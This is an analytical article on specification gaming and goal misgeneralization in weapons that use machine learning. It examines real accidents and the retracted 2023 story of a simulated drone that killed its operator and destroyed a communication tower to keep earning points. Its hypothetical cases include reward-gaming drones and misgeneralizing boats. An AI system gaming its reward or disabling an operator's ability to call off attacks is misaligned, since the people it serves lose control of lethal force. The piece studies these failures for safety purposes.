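# Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization in weapons that use machine learning

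## What are specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, and where can learning enter a weapon?

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization are two ways a machine-learning system can perform skilfully and still do something its makers did not want. In specification gaming, the system scores well on its objective as written while defeating the purpose behind it. In goal misgeneralization, the objective was correct, but the trained system competently pursues a different goal once conditions change. Researchers have found both in games, simulated robots and language models. Militaries now use machine learning in weapons and in the software that helps choose targets, so the same failures could in principle appear there. Whether they can appear in a given weapon depends on which parts of it were learned and on the kind of learning used.

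### Two kinds of learning

Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In supervised learning, engineers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the program's answers match the labels. Training on thousands of photographs labelled "tank" or "truck", for example, produces a classifier, a program that takes an image and outputs a label. The engineers don't specify which features of a photograph the program should use. Training favours whatever predicts the label, which may include a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it.

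In reinforcement learning, a program learns from points rather than from correct answers supplied in advance. The program acts, usually in a simulator, and a rule called the reward function gives it points based on what happens next. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm adjusts the program's parameters to favor actions that led to more points. The result is a policy, a learned rule that determines what the system does based on what it observes. The reward function is used during training, and the finished policy normally runs without it. A drone with such a policy would use the behavior it learned in training without calculating points in flight.

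*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both kinds of learning in the same way. Training looks for a function f that maps inputs X to outputs Y. For a classifier, X holds images and Y holds labels; for a policy, X holds observations and Y holds actions. A scoring function rates functions on the training data, and the algorithm selects one that scores well. Two functions, f₁ and f₂, can both score well on that data but behave differently on other inputs. The training score cannot separate them, so which one training produces depends on the model's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

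The difference between f₁ and f₂ tends to appear under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training. Such shifts are common in war. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Steckler (2026) describes inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens and heat-masking cloaks in Ukraine, and expects adversaries to deliberately behave in ways that training data did not contain.

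### Getting the points without doing the job

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind gave the standard account of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their leading example is a robot arm that Popov and colleagues trained in 2017 to stack Lego. The designers wanted the arm to put a red block on top of a blue block, but they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block.

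The flaw is that the rule gives the same number of points for flipping the red block as for stacking it. The block's bottom face is one block's height above the table whether the block sits on a blue block of the same size or lies upside down on the table. The arm learned to flip the block, which takes one fairly easy movement, whereas stacking requires it to grasp, lift, align and release the block.

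Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to be aligned with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy to omit, though they seem obvious in hindsight. The researchers attribute the fault to the task specification, not the learning algorithm, which had found a good way to earn the reward the designers offered. A weaker algorithm might never have found the flip. A flaw in a reward function can therefore remain harmless through years of mediocre training methods and start to matter when developers adopt a better one. Specification gaming is also called reward hacking when the flawed objective is a reward function, as it is here.

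### The right objective and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward function rewards the right behavior throughout training. It happens when a different goal earns the same reward under training conditions, and the system competently pursues that goal once conditions change. In a capability failure, by contrast, the system does nothing competently in the new conditions.

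A hypothetical unmanned interceptor boat shows how goal misgeneralization differs from a capability failure. Engineers train the boat in simulation and reward it only for reaching a hostile vessel. In every simulated run, the hostile vessel is also the fastest on the water, so "go to the hostile vessel" and "go to the fastest vessel" earn identical scores, and training may produce either behavior. At sea, the boat meets a slow hostile trawler and a fast ambulance launch, and it steers skillfully around buoys and fishing boats to reach the ambulance. This is goal misgeneralization, because the boat kept its navigation skills but used them to pursue a kind of vessel it was never rewarded for reaching. If fog had blinded its cameras and left it turning in circles, that would have been a capability failure.

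Shah and colleagues make the definition stricter in one respect by requiring that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that engineers could tune it to do the task well faster than they could train it from scratch. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. "Goal" here describes only behaviour, so the system need not represent a goal internally. Shah and colleagues distinguish this failure from a loss of capability because a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do much more damage than one that acts aimlessly, as the interceptor that flies at the ambulance is more dangerous than the one that circles. Their experiments with simulated agents support this reasoning.

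### What makes a weapon autonomous

The American definition of an autonomous weapon keeps the term distinct from "AI weapon", though public debate often treats the two as the same. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose targets and attack them with no further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, provided they could attack without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon is one whose makers intend it to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group would be a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, rather than a model of tank.

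These definitions classify a weapon by who selects the target, regardless of whether its software was learned from data or written by a programmer. The directive deals with AI in separate clauses, which add requirements for systems that contain it. An autonomous weapon therefore need not use machine learning. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radar emitters, and that arguably met the Pentagon's definition. Engineers can write rules for homing in on a known kind of radio signal. A weapon can also use machine learning without being classed as autonomous. If a drone used learned vision software to follow a tank that its pilot had picked out, the directive would class it as semi-autonomous.

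The directive's wording may change. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the text and told it to hold annual reviews after that. The 90 days ran out in early September without public word of a new version. In a letter to the defense secretary about the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) described the directive as the core Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons since January 2023.

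### Where the learning sits

A weapon can use machine learning to recognise targets, to steer or manoeuvre, and to plan, which covers choices such as what to attack first, when, and with which of several drones. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 that weapons use learning in these ways is strong for recognition and unclear for steering. For planning, the evidence points mostly to software outside the weapon.

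Militaries already use learned recognition. Steckler reports that Ukrainian startups have put automatic target recognition, software that detects or classifies military targets in sensor data, on low-cost drones. He finds that vision models handle predefined categories of equipment and personnel reasonably well, though the best detectors that fit on a small onboard processor perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. The US military also uses learned recognition away from the weapon. Its Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir, has relied mainly on computer vision, and an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited that technology with raising the pace of targeting from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000. More systems are on the way. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner,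 2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, in which three of the Pentagon's AI projects included weapons for target recognition and counter-camouflage. However, a weapon described as having automatic target recognition does not necessarily use machine learning, since Steckler points out that American weapons had such recognition for decades before modern AI.

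It is harder to tell from outside whether a weapon's steering is learned. Many drones in Ukraine have terminal guidance, which keeps them flying toward a target the pilot has already selected after the radio link drops, and some navigate by camera when jamming blocks GPS. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law supplies AI guidance modules at $300 per drone. Steckler cites a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies which found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from roughly 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, although the strikes remain imprecise. However, a guidance module can pair a learned tracker, which marks the target in each video frame, with an ordinary control rule that turns the drone toward the mark. In that design, only the recognition is learned, and the drone has no policy shaped by reward. The published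 figures fit this design as well as they fit a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so they don't show that armies have fielded such a policy.

Most learned planning aboard weapons is still immature. To judge whether a tank is already wrecked, for example, a drone would need a system that combines images with language-based reasoning. According to Steckler, such systems remain largely confined to simulations and demonstrations, and on drone hardware they take far longer to reach a decision than a battlefield would allow. Swarming, in which drones coordinate among themselves, still operates under at least one pilot's control, and in January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the state of it "overstated". The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to recognise targets and coordinate attacks as a group, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's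 chief executive said that an operator must still decide whether each attack goes ahead.

Russia's V2U drone may be an exception. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition. Just Security relays reports that it can use AI to perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved. This is hard to reconcile with Steckler's statement, eighteen months later, that all unmanned systems still require at least one human pilot. Even if the Ukrainian account is right, the V2U may not have learned how to choose its targets. A recogniser that outputs "tank, 95 percent" and one hand-written line of code that orders an attack above 90 percent would together make an autonomous weapon, even though no reward function had taught it how to choose.

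Software trained partly with reinforcement learning has nonetheless been used in war, for desk work. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning to shape how the models respond and carry out tasks. Anthropic's Claude, one such model, became part of Maven, where it streamlined the operators' work, and the same official put the resulting pace at 5,000 a day. Scale AI promotes a further step it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would plan and carry out actions in several stages. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, and according to Just Security it is unclear whether such agents would count as weapon systems.

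### Why a recogniser cannot game its score

Which failure is possible depends on where learning enters the weapon. A recogniser is trained on a fixed collection of labelled pictures. Its answers don't change the pictures or their labels, so it can raise its score only by matching more of the labels, and it has no equivalent of the flipped block. But it can match the labels for the wrong reason. If every missile launcher in the collection stands on concrete and every truck stands on grass, a recogniser that has learned to detect concrete scores exactly as well as one that has learned to detect launchers. These two recognisers correspond to Shah and colleagues' f₁ and f₂, and the one that detects concrete has learned a shortcut.

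For a policy, the reward function scores the state of the world after the policy has acted, and the policy's actions help bring that state about. Many states may score well, including some the designers didn't foresee, and reinforcement learning in effect searches among them. Training makes actions that earned reward more frequent, whatever the reason they earned it, so the search doesn't require cunning.

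One weapon could contain both a classification error and specification gaming. For example, engineers might train a drone's search policy by giving it a point each time its recogniser confirms a launcher. If the recogniser mistakes a certain farm trailer for a launcher when the camera is low and behind the trailer, flights that happen to reach that position earn extra points, and training makes the policy fly there more often. The recogniser's mistake is a classification error, and the policy's learned exploitation of it is specification gaming.

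The boundary depends on how much one counts as the specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment. By that definition, a collection of pictures with every launcher on concrete is a bad specification, and the detector that learned to recognize concrete fully satisfies it. Keeping the word "gaming" for systems that act is useful in practice because the two problems have different first repairs. The first repair for a shortcut is more varied pictures, with some launchers on grass, while the first repair for the Lego arm is a better rule for awarding points.

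Goal misgeneralization is harder to confine to policies. Shah and colleagues wrote their definition for any learning system, and a recogniser that sorts vehicles perfectly by the ground beneath them arguably does one task well while failing at another. But the recogniser only labels images and does not pursue a goal over time. Another part of the weapon, or a person who trusts the label, makes the turn toward the target or the decision to fire.

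## How does a misaligned weapon differ from one that malfunctions?

When a weapon kills the wrong people, the wreckage can look the same whether a pin sheared or a trained policy steered skilfully toward the wrong thing. The repairs differ, though. A stronger pin cures a broken mount, but it does nothing for a policy that learned to chase the fastest boat on the water. Three questions help an investigator tell these causes apart:

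- Did every part work as its makers built or trained it?
- Was the system competently pursuing something?
- Would a more capable version do more harm?

Like "goal", "pursuing" describes only behaviour. A weapon pursues a result if it keeps acting toward it and adjusts when something gets in the way. "More capable" means more skilful at what the weapon was already doing. It doesn't include extra firepower, because a bigger warhead makes every accident worse, whatever its cause. "Harm" here means harm that the makers did not want.

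| Kind of failure | Every part worked? | Competent pursuit? | More skill, more unwanted harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | No | Usually not | No |
| Capability failure | Yes | No | No |
| Misalignment-type failure | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone corrects the objective or the training |

The interceptor boat that chased an ambulance launch gets a yes in every column. Its cameras and rudder worked, it steered around obstacles toward the launch, and with better navigation it would have reached the launch sooner. The simulated drone in the retracted 2023 story, which supposedly attacked its operator to protect its score, would also get a yes in every column.

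After most accidents, engineers can't test whether a more capable weapon would produce the unwanted outcome more or less often, because nobody has a better version to try. With a learned system they sometimes can, by saving copies of the policy at several stages of training, running them all in the simulator, and comparing how often the outcome occurs.

### The Lohatla gun, 2007

On October 12, 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured fifteen at an army training centre at Lohatla, in South Africa's Northern Cape. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the accident to parliament (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns stood 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets between 1,500 and 2,000 metres away. The crews had set them to manual mode, in which they aim the gun and then clamp the barrel in position. The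 gun at the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, toward its neighbours, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second.

In the first days, ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported that the defence force was looking into a possible software glitch, though the force's spokesman told a newspaper that the working assumption was a mechanical problem. Semono reported in *Lekota* (2008) that the board of inquiry found a mechanical cause, a broken connection between the selector for the gun's hand motor and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun sideways. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Engelbrecht reported in *Software acquitted* (2008) that the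 board and the police both ruled out software and human negligence.

On these findings, the gun malfunctioned, because a broken part kept it from working as built. Nothing in the published findings suggests that the gun was aiming at its neighbours, and with a sounder gearbox it would have stayed pointed at the range. A software glitch would also have counted as a malfunction, because the program would have failed to do what its programmers designed it to do.

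Richard Young, a defence IT expert whom Engelbrecht interviewed, was sure that there had been negligence. He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside a set arc. Pieter Groenewald, defence spokesman of the opposition Freedom Front Plus, raised a similar point about the gun's static safety pins and complained in Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* that many questions had gone unanswered. Neither Semono nor Engelbrecht explains how a gun with a clamped barrel could turn through a right angle. If Young is right, human error was also a cause, but the gearbox connection still broke. Malfunction is the best-supported classification, though the public record doesn't settle the question.

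### The Patriot and the Tornado, 2003

On March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The battery's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. As the Tornado began its descent at about 18,000 feet, its path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not reply to the battery's IFF query. The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, had about a minute to decide,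 and fired.

The criteria were "very broad" because they reflected the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. It counted them among eight contributory factors, which also included the rules of engagement, a fault in the Tornado's IFF equipment, and training that taught Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system. The inquiry also blamed "autonomous" operation. People made the decision to fire, and by "autonomous" the inquiry meant that the battery lacked its own voice and data links to headquarters.

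American investigators emphasized the aircraft's role more. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command traced the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF equipment and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

Whether every part worked therefore depends on which equipment one counts as part of the system. The Tornado's IFF equipment malfunctioned, most likely because its power supply failed, and the inquiry concluded that a reply would have prevented the attack. The battery also lacked the codes for one type of IFF query. But it operated as its makers had designed it to. Its equipment for encrypted queries worked throughout, and its computer applied the criteria it held.

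The battery also acted competently, in that it tracked and destroyed an object that matched its description of a threat. More skill at telling aircraft from missiles would have spared the Tornado, but more speed with the same criteria could have made things worse by leaving less time for correction. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

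The Patriot failure comes close to misalignment because the battery correctly applied criteria that were themselves bad. But people had programmed those criteria, and no algorithm had searched for behaviour that would satisfy them, so calling the failure "specification gaming" would stretch the term.

### The Zaporizhzhia drone, 2026

The drone that killed three people near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, reportedly carried a learned recogniser. The New York Times published the story on August 24, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) details the evidence. Ukrainian investigators examined the remains of several Russian Molniya drones that struck the city. They found cameras and a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six,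 none of which was transmitting radio signals. The investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, such as a gas station, and that the drone then picks its final target there, such as a propane tank.

The deaths and the hardware in other drones of this kind are well established. Ukrainian officials showed the Times two such drones that had failed to explode, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) notes that Nvidia recognised its module in the photographs. The account of how the drones choose targets comes from the Ukrainian side and from specialists who examined the wreckage. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system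 killing civilians.

There is less evidence about the fatal drone itself. Its wreckage does not appear in the Times article. Meduza reports that experts could read the unencrypted computer of "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", but according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, the readable data came from drones that had not exploded. If so, the public evidence shows what similar drones carried, but not what this one's computer held.

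Even the label "fully autonomous" in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) is open to argument under the American definition. An operator reportedly chose the gas station. If the drone could attack only the tanks there, a lawyer might argue that the operator had selected them as a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. If it would have attacked any propane tank it came across, it was autonomous.

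Poor flying reportedly caused the deaths. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded short of its target, while Tu.no says it crashed into a wall. If these accounts are right, this was a capability failure, in which the drone had the goal its operators gave it but lacked the skill to reach it. But a jammed control surface or damage from ground fire could also explain the crash, and either would make it a malfunction. Another possibility is that the recogniser mistook something on the building for a propane tank and the drone flew accurately at that object. To tell which explanation is correct, an investigator would need the flight video, the recogniser's output during the last seconds and, ideally, the training pictures. None of the published accounts includes these, so nobody outside the investigation can classify the crash.

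The case also shows why the question about capability must be limited to unwanted harm. A more skilful drone would have rounded the building and hit the propane tanks, perhaps killing more people, but its operators had sent it there to do that. Misalignment is a gap between a weapon and its makers' intentions, so a weapon without it can still do terrible things.

### Where the Pentagon's list would put it

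The causes of failure listed in Directive 3000.09 help show whether official categories can include misalignment. The Department of Defense defines failure as a loss of intended functionality or an inability "to perform as intended or designed". The causes it lists include "human error, faulty human-machine interaction, malfunctions, communications degradation, software coding errors", cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

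A misalignment failure meets the definition because a weapon that works as trained, but toward something its makers did not want, is not working as "intended". The list of causes has no separate entry for misalignment. Goal misgeneralization fits best under unanticipated situations, because the interceptor boat met a fast ambulance launch and its simulator had never contained one. Specification gaming fits best under human error, since people wrote the flawed reward function. "Software coding errors" is a poor match because the code may calculate exactly the reward its designers specified. If an enemy works out which shortcut a recogniser uses and builds a dummy to exploit it, the failure belongs under decoys.

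The Patriot's overly broad criteria are just as hard to place on the list. An aircraft descending toward its own base is hardly an unanticipated situation, and the inquiry reported no coding error. The list omits wrong specifications, whether people wrote them or training produced them.

This omission doesn't exempt such failures from the policy. The directive presents its list as open-ended, and it defines an unintended engagement by its result, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The omission could still mislead an investigation, because the cause an investigator names tends to influence the fix they propose. An investigator who attributes the boat's attack to an unanticipated situation may recommend keeping the boat away from crowded waters, which would leave the learned goal in place. The 2012 edition of the directive,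 which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it appeared, had almost the same list. In the 2023 edition, the Pentagon added requirements for AI elsewhere but no cause of failure specific to learned systems.

### An old error under a new name?

Safety engineers have good reason to doubt that misalignment needs its own category. In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, Nancy Leveson distinguishes two approaches to accidents. Reliability engineers assume that accidents happen because components fail, so they build better components and add backups. System safety engineers also look for accidents in which the components all work but interact in a harmful way. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes the same point against the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of accidents concentrated on failures.

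In Leveson's account, in almost every software accident the program does what its specification requires, and the specification is wrong. One of her examples is an aircraft's weapons management computer, which was designed to keep the load even, so that the plane would fly level, by balancing the release of weapons and empty fuel tanks. The computer would release a bomb or a tank even when the plane was upside down, and the released object would dent the wing and roll off. In another example, an F-16's computer raised the landing gear on a test pilot's command while the aircraft was standing on the runway, because nobody had required it to check for weight on the wheels.

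The answer to each diagnostic question is yes for the weapons computer. Every part worked, the computer competently kept the load even, and a faster balancer would have dropped the bomb onto the wing sooner. Yet the computer ran ordinary hand-written software. The questions distinguish misalignment from malfunction but not from a flawed requirement.

Leveson also describes three ways in which correct software can be unsafe, and these cover much of what is called misalignment. The required behaviour may itself be dangerous, the requirements may omit something that safety depends on, or the software may do more than the requirements call for. The Lego arm's reward function was an incomplete requirement, while an interceptor boat that chases ambulances does something its requirements never called for. The idea is not new to weapons either. Leveson traces system safety to the first intercontinental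 ballistic missiles of the 1950s, which had an unacceptable number of accidents that could not be blamed on pilots, because the missiles had none. On this view, militaries need to write better requirements and analyse hazards earlier, as safety engineers have long advised, and talk of misaligned weapons adds little.

### What learning changes

Defenders of a separate category can answer that a learned criterion is not written down anywhere. People had chosen the Patriot's criteria and programmed them in, so the RAF board of inquiry could compare them with the threat from Iraq and conclude that they were too wide. Leveson's methods depend on records of this kind. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of her book *Engineering a Safer World*, she asks engineers to link each design decision to the goals and constraints behind it, so that a reader can follow the record from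 high-level requirements down to components.

When a weapon uses machine learning, that record is incomplete. Engineers can document the pictures, the labels and the training procedure, but the rule that connects a picture to a label is spread across many parameters, and nobody chose it. In the case of the Russian drones, Ukrainian experts reportedly found code showing which categories of object the makers had trained the system to attack. A list of categories shows that the drone looks for propane tanks, but not which features the network uses to identify them. It might rely on a pale cylinder or on the forecourt around it, much as some radar recognisers have relied on the background behind a vehicle.

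The contrast with hand-written programs is weaker than it first appears. People can read these programs line by line, but many are too large to check in full. Leveson's model of the logic in TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, has about 10⁴⁰ states, and no test programme could cover more than a small fraction of them. A reward function is also written down, and the Lego arm's designers could find the flaw in theirs by reading it. Because the flaw in specification gaming lies in a written reward function, the missing record distinguishes only goal misgeneralization and learned shortcuts from older design errors.

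Specification gaming differs from an ordinary malfunction because training actively searches for flaws in the objective. The fault in the weapons management computer did no damage until a plane was upside down during a release. Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on that kind of coincidence, because it runs so many trials. Suppose a flaw in a drone's reward function affects one flight in 100,000. A hand-written program with an equally rare flaw would have about a 1 percent chance of encountering it in a thousand flights, while a training run of ten million simulated flights would encounter it about 100 times. If exploiting the flaw earns more reward than doing the job, the learning algorithm can make the exploit more frequent until it appears on nearly every flight.

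Leveson warns that making software more reliable will not make it safer if its requirements are wrong. If a weapon's reward function is flawed, better training can even make the weapon more dangerous.

The search also helps testers, which somewhat weakens the reply. Once training has turned a rare exploit into a habit, anyone watching a few test flights is likely to see it, whereas a bomb released upside down might never occur in a test. The flaws that survive testing are those that look like success on the testers' own instruments. If testers count launchers with the same recogniser that was used to train the search drone, they will count the farm trailers it learned to find as launchers, and the results will look excellent.

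The reply does not show that specification gaming has a new kind of cause. A bad reward function is a flawed requirement, so Leveson's advice to look for hazards in the requirements applies directly. Machine learning does make that advice more urgent, because a flaw that might have stayed dormant for years in hand-written software can become the weapon's normal behaviour by the end of training. The objection is weaker against goal misgeneralization, because a boat could learn to pursue ambulances even if engineers had audited every line of its reward function and found nothing wrong.

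## Did a simulated drone turn on its operator in 2023?

A simulated drone almost certainly did not turn on its operator in 2023. In May of that year, a US Air Force colonel told a conference in London about a simulated drone that killed its operator to protect its score. By June 2 he had said that the Air Force never ran such a simulation and that he had been describing a thought experiment. He still maintained that a real system could plausibly behave that way. Many later retellings confuse the claim that this happened with the claim that it could.

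### The talk and the written summary

The colonel was Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He also led the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a hub for testing drones and autonomous aircraft, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. These roles gave his audience good reason to think he was describing his own people's work. He spoke at the Royal Aeronautical Society's Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit, held on May 23 and 24 with just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates.

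Most people know the story from the society's write-up, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023). Four paragraphs of this long article cover Hamilton's talk, and others cover topics such as dispersed Swedish air bases and late payments to small suppliers. The heading of Hamilton's part, "AI – is Skynet here already?", refers to the computer network that turns on humanity in the Terminator films.

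In Hamilton's account, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites, and a human operator gave or withheld final approval. "We were training it in simulation to identify and target a SAM threat," Hamilton said. The drone earned points by destroying the missiles, but the operator sometimes told it not to attack a threat it had correctly identified. So it killed the operator, who Hamilton said "was keeping it from accomplishing its objective".

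In the story, the trainers tried to fix this by penalizing the drone for killing the operator. The drone then destroyed the communication tower the operator used to call off attacks. If this had happened, both the killing and the attack on the tower would have been specification gaming. The drone earned points for destroying missile sites but not for obeying the operator, and the new penalty didn't cover cutting the operator's link to the drone.

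Hamilton told the story to argue that nobody should discuss AI or autonomy without discussing ethics, and he warned the audience against relying too much on systems that are easy to trick. As a description of an experiment, his account lacked a date, the simulator's name and the number of runs. The War Zone asked whether the test had been entirely virtual, and how a drone that needed human approval for a strike could have attacked anyone without it. Gizmodo complained of "decidedly fuzzy details".

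### June 1

The story spread widely on Thursday, June 1, about a week after the summit. That day, the radio station 98.7 The River published *It looks like the machines are already taking over* (2023), which credited a tweet by Armand Domalewski, who had found the passage in the society's summary. The Guardian (2023) reported "a virtual test staged by the US military" as fact.

The details changed as the story spread. In The Guardian's early version, the drone attacked "anyone who interfered", although Hamilton had mentioned only one operator and one tower. A widely shared tweet, which the British fact-checkers at Full Fact reproduced in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), told the story in five sentences without the word "simulation" and referred to several operators and towers. The word appeared in the attached screenshot, but a reader who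 skipped the screenshot could have thought that people had died. Channel 4's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* pointed out that nobody had suggested the operator or the tower was real.

The story's timing helped it spread. Earlier that week Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher and Turing Award winner, had told the BBC that the military should not have AI powers at all. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later said that the story might have interested only a few niche communities a year earlier.

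### The correction and the denial

On June 2 Hamilton contacted the society's magazine, and the society added a notice to its summary. In it, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said "We've never run that experiment" and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

The Air Force issued its own denial the same day. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, said the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations", as Demarest (2023) reported in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*. She added that the colonel's comments were probably "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal".

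These two explanations don't fit together well. Stefanek blamed whoever took Hamilton's comments out of context, and the Air Force later told the defence news site DefenseScoop that it had responded to "inaccurate reporting". Hamilton blamed his own words, and the society's quotations support him. "We trained the system" is how a person describes something that he and his colleagues did. The journalists who believed it repeated, more or less faithfully, what the Air Force's own head of AI testing appeared to have said, but they should have asked him before publishing.

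The War Zone also doubted the denial. It wondered whether a press office at headquarters would know about an obscure virtual test at Eglin, and it had heard nothing back from the test wing there. Full Fact acknowledged that it could not check every simulation the Air Force or its partners might have run. These are fair doubts about Stefanek's statement alone, but they count for less against Hamilton's, because he commanded part of that test wing and was the only known source for the story. He had an obvious interest in ending the fuss, so his word doesn't completely settle the matter, but no participant, document or date has emerged to support the original version. On June 5 the American fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim false in Tuquero (2023), *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*.

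Hamilton's denial was also limited to testing weaponised AI "in this way", and the American military does put AI into simulated combat. Undark's *The Military’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2020 programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot in five straight simulated dogfights. Nobody reported that the AI pilot had attacked its own side.

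### What Hamilton kept

Hamilton withdrew every event in the story: the training, the dead operator, the penalty and the ruined tower. He still maintained that such things could happen. He said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to "realise that this is a plausible outcome". The notice made a slightly stronger claim, describing the thought experiment as based on "plausible scenarios and likely outcomes", but gave no grounds for calling them plausible or likely.

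The change affects what the story can prove. If the Air Force had run the test, engineers could have asked for the reward function and flight logs, repeated the training and seen whether the drone behaved the same way. A thought experiment is an argument, so its strength depends on its assumptions about how the drone was trained and what it could have learned about operators and towers, which Hamilton did not spell out.

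Hamilton did not say whose thought experiment it was. Full Fact could not find out where outside the military it began, and nobody appears to have traced it publicly since. The photo caption on Demarest's article omits "outside the military" and calls it a thought experiment "from the service". Improve the News' *US military denies AI-controlled drone killed its operator*, which sets rival readings of the news side by side, attributes the story to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that pursues the making of paperclips at everyone's expense, but offers no evidence for the connection. In both stories a machine with a single narrow aim treats people as obstacles, but the idea was common enough by 2023 that Hamilton could have picked it up almost anywhere.

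He has continued to speak publicly about AI, apparently without clearing this up. Eddins (2024), in *At Altitude*, interviewed him for Airman Magazine, an Air Force publication, in a recording more than an hour long. In his written introduction, Eddins regrets that films and social media so often show AI turning violently on its creators, but he does not mention the drone. The episode notes for another appearance, on Wings Museum's *Behind the Wings* podcast, include the point that a "Hollywood Bias" makes AI seem scarier than it is, because AI is software that has to follow narrow rules set by humans. This can be consistent with calling the drone story a "plausible outcome", since a rule that gives points for destroyed missile sites is a narrow rule set by humans, and the drone in the story followed it exactly.

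### Four specialists respond

In the following weeks, DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* gathered the views of four people with long experience of the Pentagon or military AI. Three said they had first reacted with suspicion or with alarm at how the story was spreading. The fourth, a serving official, did not describe a first reaction. The four drew rather different conclusions from the story.

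Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was the most dismissive. He had guessed from the start that Hamilton was passing on the results of a "BOGGSAT", military slang for a bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table, discussing hypotheticals. He told people who said after the retraction that it could have happened, "Actually, no — it couldn't have happened", but his next sentence was milder, saying he didn't think it could have happened "the way it was described".

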